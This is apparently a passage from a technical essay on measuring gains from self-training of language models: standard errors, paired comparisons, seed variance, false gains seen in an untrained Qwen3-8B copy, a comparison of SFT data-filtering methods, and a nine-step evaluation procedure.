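At 50% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error of measured accuracy is √(0.25/500), or about 2.2 points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error √2 times as large, about 3.2 points. To meet the usual 95% standard, a gain has to exceed 1.96 times that, or about 6.2 points, and many published gains from self-training are smaller.

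Comparing the models question by question makes the test more sensitive at no extra cost, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends. Two models tend to fail on the same hard questions, and this shared difficulty cancels out:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

Suppose that on a 500-question test, the trained model correctly answers 40 questions the original got wrong, but misses 20 the original got right. The net gain is 4 percentage points. The paired standard error is √(60 − 20²/500)/500, or about 1.5 points, so the gain is 2.6 standard errors. Treating the two models' scores as independent would make the gain only 1.3 standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises publishing these paired differences and their standard errors.

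Small tests are especially unreliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each with different random seeds and found that pass@1 had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, one more correct answer raises the score by over three points. Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

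None of these formulas account for randomness in training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), one training configuration scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 with three seeds, a wider spread than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study. In the low-scoring run, the model left out the required answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so much of the spread may come from formatting. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports less variation, with standard deviations across seeds of under half a point for a 32B code model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7B one. Because the spread differs so much between setups, a team has to measure it on its own.

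### Gains in a model that never trained

Xu and colleagues measured noise by evaluating an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B in the same way as their trained models. Anything this copy seems to learn or forget is measurement error.

With a single answer per problem and random sampling turned off, the untrained copy appeared to learn 6 of 200 MATH problems and forget 9. In a trained model, researchers could mistake such changes for evidence that training causes more forgetting than learning. Most of these changes came from servers processing requests in batches, which slightly alters the arithmetic. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

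A common test for new abilities also produced false gains. It counts a problem as newly solved if the original model failed all 128 attempts and the trained model succeeded at least once. By this measure, the untrained copy newly solved 7 of the 25 AIME problems it had failed before. Chance explains this, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average can easily fail 128 times and then succeed in the next 128. Requiring two successes seemed to remove the false gains in that comparison, but across 110 comparisons between evaluations of untrained models, the rate of false gains was still 5.8%.

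The solution was to pool 11 evaluations of the untrained model, giving 1,408 attempts per problem, and test statistically whether each problem's success rate had risen, correcting for testing many problems at once. This method found no improvements when applied to the untrained copy. The extra evaluations were already available, because every training run in the study had begun by testing the same untrained model. About nine evaluations were needed for the estimated false rate to stabilize.

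They then compared three ways of filtering data for SFT, each over three rounds. The table shows changes in accuracy by seed. The medium problems are MATH problems that the model solved about half the time.

| Source of accepted answers | Medium problems | AIME 2025 and 2026 | Improved, out of 22 rarely solved AIME problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers that match the key | +5.6, +5.6, +6.9 | +1.8 | 2 |
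| Own majority answers | +4.0, −2.8, −1.0 | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 0 to 2 |
| A stronger model | −0.4 | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 8 to 11 |

On the medium problems, all three seeds show a gain from checking answers against the key, but the gain from majority answers did not hold up. A team that ran only the first seed would have reported an improvement on both sets. Self-training did little for problems that the original model almost never solved, whereas distillation clearly helped. But on the ten problems that the original model never solved in 1,408 attempts, even distillation's lead over majority answers could be due to chance.

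Training also caused real losses. In the run with the answer key that covered all 1,163 medium problems, the model went from mostly failing to mostly solving 149 problems, and from mostly solving to mostly failing 106. Untrained copies typically showed about ten changes in each direction. Over half of the 106 losses were larger than any change in an untrained copy, so the model forgot a good deal even though its average rose by 5.6 points.

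The distilled model's −0.4 is misleading for another reason. The model had picked up its teacher's long-winded style, and after one round the share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. Accuracy on the answers it finished rose from 65.6% to 84.5%.

These experiments used one model family, short training and SFT without negatives, so longer runs or preference pairs might do better. The lessons about measurement apply more widely than the results for each method.

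### Judging a run

The following procedure combines these precautions.

1. Set aside two groups of problems before training, one for deciding when to stop and one for the final score. Picking the best of five equally good checkpoints can inflate a score on 500 questions by up to 2.6 points, so the score that picked the checkpoint can't also be the result.
2. Evaluate the untrained model at least twice with the same prompts, sampling settings and length limit as the trained one. The difference between these evaluations shows how much change to expect from noise. Record the share of unfinished and unreadable answers each time.
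3. Score the model with a check that played no part in training. If training used majority votes, use true answers. If it used public tests, use hidden ones, and if it used a judging model, use people or a different judge.
4. Repeat the whole procedure, including sampling, with at least three seeds. Report every result as well as the average, and compare models question by question.
5. Report pass@1 together with pass@k at a large k. If the first rises and the second falls, the model has become more reliable on some problems and lost others.
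6. Test a second task and the model's conduct, with enough questions to detect a change that matters. In *Phantom Gains*, a test with 10 harmful requests suggested that refusals had fallen by 10 points. With 50 requests, three tests of another trained model gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, so even that many can't settle the question.
7. Read about 100 accepted outputs by hand in every round, looking for spurious steps and for final answers that recur across unrelated problems. Finding no errors in 100 still allows a true error rate of up to about 3%. If training uses pairs, read the negatives too.
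8. Train an RFT baseline on the same positives, with its own tuned learning rate. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, SFT on the confident positives scored 53.1% on held-out MMMU questions, within a point of DPO on the same pairs. With 200 questions, that difference is too small to show that the negatives helped.
9. Fix a stopping rule in advance. One reasonable rule is to compare each round with the best earlier checkpoint on the first group of held-out problems, and to stop after two rounds in a row without a gain of two paired standard errors. If accuracy falls by that much, or unfinished or identical answers suddenly become common, go back to the earlier checkpoint at once and repair the check before training again.
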